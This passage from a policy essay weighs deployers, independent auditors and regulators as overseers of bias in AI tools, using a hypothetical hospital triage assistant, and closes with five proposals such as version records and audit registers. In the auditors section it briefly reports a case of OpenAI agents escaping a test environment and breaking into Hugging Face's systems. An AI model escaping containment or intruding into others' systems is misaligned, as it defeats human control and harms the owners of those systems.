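But many deployers lack the means to monitor these systems. In a white paper, the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, calls this a "capacity chasm". DHInsights reports that community health centres, rural hospitals and city hospitals that treat many poor patients are often the least able to evaluate AI or challenge its makers. A village school with one technician is even less able to test an AI essay grader.

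American hospitals are also about to lose their right to model cards, because the federal health technology office finalized its HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small and safety-net health systems. This seems sensible, since a clinic can at least ask who tested a tool and on which patients. But a contract clause helps only if the vendor agrees, and a small clinic has little power to insist. It is reasonable to hold deployers responsible for their choice of tool and for what happens to their patients, but not for information that a vendor refuses to give them.

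### Independent auditors, because insiders have conflicts of interest

Outsiders uncovered many of the best-known cases of bias. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Outsider Oversight* that the US government's regular tests of face recognition did not compare demographic groups before the Gender Shades study. They argue that internal auditors concentrate on what regulators and customers care about. A company that makes policing software, for instance, listens to the police rather than to the people they stop. Uché Blackstock, an emergency physician, argues in KFF's *AI in Health Care* (2026) that the communities a tool is meant to serve should help govern it.

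An outside auditor may not be independent if the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Raji and colleagues cite research on vehicle tests, which found that car owners favour lenient inspectors. They also cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that auditors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. When the hiring software company HireVue commissioned an audit, the auditor reviewed documents about only one of its assessments and did not independently test its data or models.

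The best evidence that audits can be made more accurate comes from a two-year randomised trial of pollution audits that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors reported more accurately when a central fund, rather than the factories, paid them. But the trial also assigned these auditors at random and rechecked some of their readings, so the change in payment alone may not explain the improvement.

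Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. They also want an oversight board to set standards and discipline auditors. Their model is the board that the US Congress created to supervise company auditors after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Making auditors rotate between clients has less support because, although auditors who stay longer may become too friendly with a company, they also learn more about it. Thompson describes this conflict between independence and knowledge.

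Accreditation could make audits more consistent. In one study, food safety inspectors disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code to the same conditions, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review helped. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation to government licences, which reduce the supply of services and have a mixed record on quality. They would open accreditation to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics.

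Auditors also need access and protection from lawsuits. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising. Raji and colleagues suggest that professional standards could limit auditors' liability, and that auditors who sell a company's secrets or misuse its data could lose their accreditation. Companies often refuse access because they want to protect trade secrets, but financial auditors and nursing home inspectors routinely see confidential records.

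Outside investigators' access can be narrow when the company sets the terms. In a recent case, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. An auditor working under similar terms could easily miss bias in a triage assistant.

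### Regulators, because they can compel

A regulator with the right powers can force an AI company to give notice of a change or restore an old model, which no hospital or auditor can do. Its rules also protect careful vendors from competitors that save money by skipping tests. Bone (2026), in *Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body*, reports that Britain's NHS Race and Health Observatory wants mandatory racial equity requirements for AI in the health service. The Observatory's *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026) presents this as a way to build trust among patients from diverse communities. For the Americas, *Bias-Mitigated AI as a Foundation for Resilient and Effective Health Systems* proposes that regulators and health ministries require developers to disclose which populations their data cover and where their tools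 perform badly.

However, regulators can miss faults for a long time. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, overestimated it in Black patients, and the problem went largely unexamined for decades. Regulators also lack staff. A 2022 bill in the US Congress called for 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission to work on algorithms. New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law suggests that new duties achieve little if the regulator waits for complaints. Complaints can also come disproportionately from people who are used to being heard. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that residents of low-income and minority areas are less likely to report problems with their streets.

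A regulator doesn't have to test every system itself. It could require developers to report changes and give accredited auditors access, and it could use complaints and random checks to decide where to look. In the triage example, it could order the vendor to restore the old version, but only after someone had found the fault.

### The case against new duties

Opponents of new duties can accept that bias is harmful and still argue that discrimination is already illegal, and that more rules would cost money and delay useful tools without preventing much discrimination. Business leaders would also prefer one set of rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that government and industry leaders at its roundtable called for a national framework and public-private coordination.

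Oversight can be expensive and can misdirect inspectors' time. Listed American companies spent an average of $2.2 million each on complying with financial reporting rules, according to a study that Raji and colleagues cite. Another study in their review found that grading restaurants on hygiene took inspectors' time away from more serious hazards.

Delaying a system for an audit can do more harm than the bias the audit would find. Suppose staff without the triage assistant would miss 10% of urgent patients in both groups. The original assistant would then prevent about ten missed cases a week. If a compulsory audit delayed it by three months, the hospital would miss nearly 130 patients whom the assistant would have caught. By comparison, the hospital missed 21 extra patients in the 18 weeks after the model change.

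This is a good argument against long audits before any use, but a weak one against checks while the assistant is running. After the change, patients who need an interpreter are worse off with the assistant than without it, because it misses 12% of them and staff would miss 10%. If the hospital knew about the problem, it could switch the assistant off for those patients and keep it for everyone else.

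Existing law has the same limitation, because people need evidence before they can use it. Fair housing groups won access to data on Facebook's advertising through a legal settlement, so lawsuits can work. Yet it took repeated audits to discover that Facebook's housing and job adverts still discriminated after the company promised to stop. Raji and colleagues also suggest using existing law to make audits cheaper and more precise. Checking whether a platform breaks a particular section of housing law is a clearer task than checking whether it is biased.

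### Five proposals

The arguments for different parties are partly compatible, since each party can do something the others can't. *When Innovation Leaves People Behind* says developers should produce representative evidence, regulators should examine results by group, and health systems should monitor what happens after purchase. It warns that fairness will remain an aspiration unless someone is clearly responsible for each job. The table applies this test to five proposals.

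| Proposal | Who would act | Who could pay | Failure it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| New audit after each model change | AI company gives notice; vendor and deployer retest | Vendor, through its price | A year-old audit of DeepSeek's model would not have revealed that its successor favoured elite founders far more |
| Version record with every answer | AI company supplies it; vendor passes it on; deployer stores it | AI company | Facchini could not establish which version of GPT-4.1 had answered in 2025 |
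| Shared local testing | Groups of hospitals or school districts | Members, with public grants for the poorest | Small and rural hospitals often used models they had not tested |
| Public register of audits | Auditors file reports; regulator runs the register | Vendors, through a fee | New York employers overwrote old audits |
| Right to human review | Deployer | Deployer | Israeli police arrested a man over a mistranslated post that no Arabic-speaking officer had read |

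**New audits after a change.** To prepare for the repeat audits that Facchini recommends, the hospital could store the records of 400 urgent patients who needed an interpreter, about 20 weeks' worth, and have doctors confirm that each case was urgent. It could then run both versions on these records. The old version would miss about 24 of the patients and the new one about 48. The hospital would find this difference within hours instead of 18 weeks, and with a few days' notice of the change, it could run the test before using the new version on any patient. Its contract would need to keep the old version available until it had the results.

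EU law will require vendors of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their life, but Facchini finds no notice period in the AI Act for changes to the underlying model. A model can also change while keeping the same name. Of the four companies in the study that offer fixed versions, only Anthropic firmly promises not to change them, and its promise excludes safety filters and default settings. In July 2026 it redeployed its Fable 5 model with a new safety filter. The hospital should therefore repeat the test about once a week, even if nobody has announced a change.

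**Version records.** Facchini wants every answer to include the model name the customer requested, the name of the model that actually answered and a code identifying its set-up. If the hospital discovered the triage assistant's fault a week after it missed the first patient, staff could use these records to find exactly when the model changed and contact the patients it had since marked as routine. The records wouldn't prevent that first miss. Storing a line of text with each answer costs almost nothing, so the general argument about cost is weak here. AI companies may still need pressure from a regulator or large customers, because the records would also help people who sue them.

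If 20 similar hospitals used the assistant and pooled their local test results, they would together see 400 urgent patients a week who needed an interpreter. They could detect the change from about a week of new patients, once they knew which patients had really been urgent. Small hospitals that could never collect enough cases alone would benefit most. The group should still report results separately for each language and hospital.

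Shared reports can help decide what to test. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, has opened its reporting network to AI errors (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). Two similar complaints from different hospitals would be a good reason to rerun the stored cases.

Raji and colleagues propose a database of audit reports, with summaries open to the public or to approved users. Before switching to a new model, a hospital could look up the results if another hospital's auditor had already tested it. Each entry would have to name the model version so that hospitals could tell whether it applied. Auditors should file the reports so that a company can't withhold a bad one. To encourage repairs, the database could follow the American rule for accounting firms, under which the oversight board does not publish certain defects that a firm corrects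 within 12 months. However, a year of secrecy would be far too long for a triage tool.

The guidelines collected in *Recommended guidelines concerning artificial intelligence and health equity* call for human deliberation to accompany AI and for AI never to be the sole decision maker. A right to review suits a student who disputes a mark, because the school can correct it a week later. It protects an emergency patient poorly because she may not know that a program classified her case as routine, and a successful appeal the next day could come too late.

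A nurse has to assess a patient who needs an interpreter, with the interpreter present, before seeing the AI assistant's urgency rating. If 100 patients a week need an interpreter, including those who turn out not to be urgent, and each assessment takes ten minutes, the hospital must pay for about 17 hours of nursing a week. It could reduce the cost by requiring these assessments only after a model change, until tests on the stored cases show that the new version is safe for these patients.
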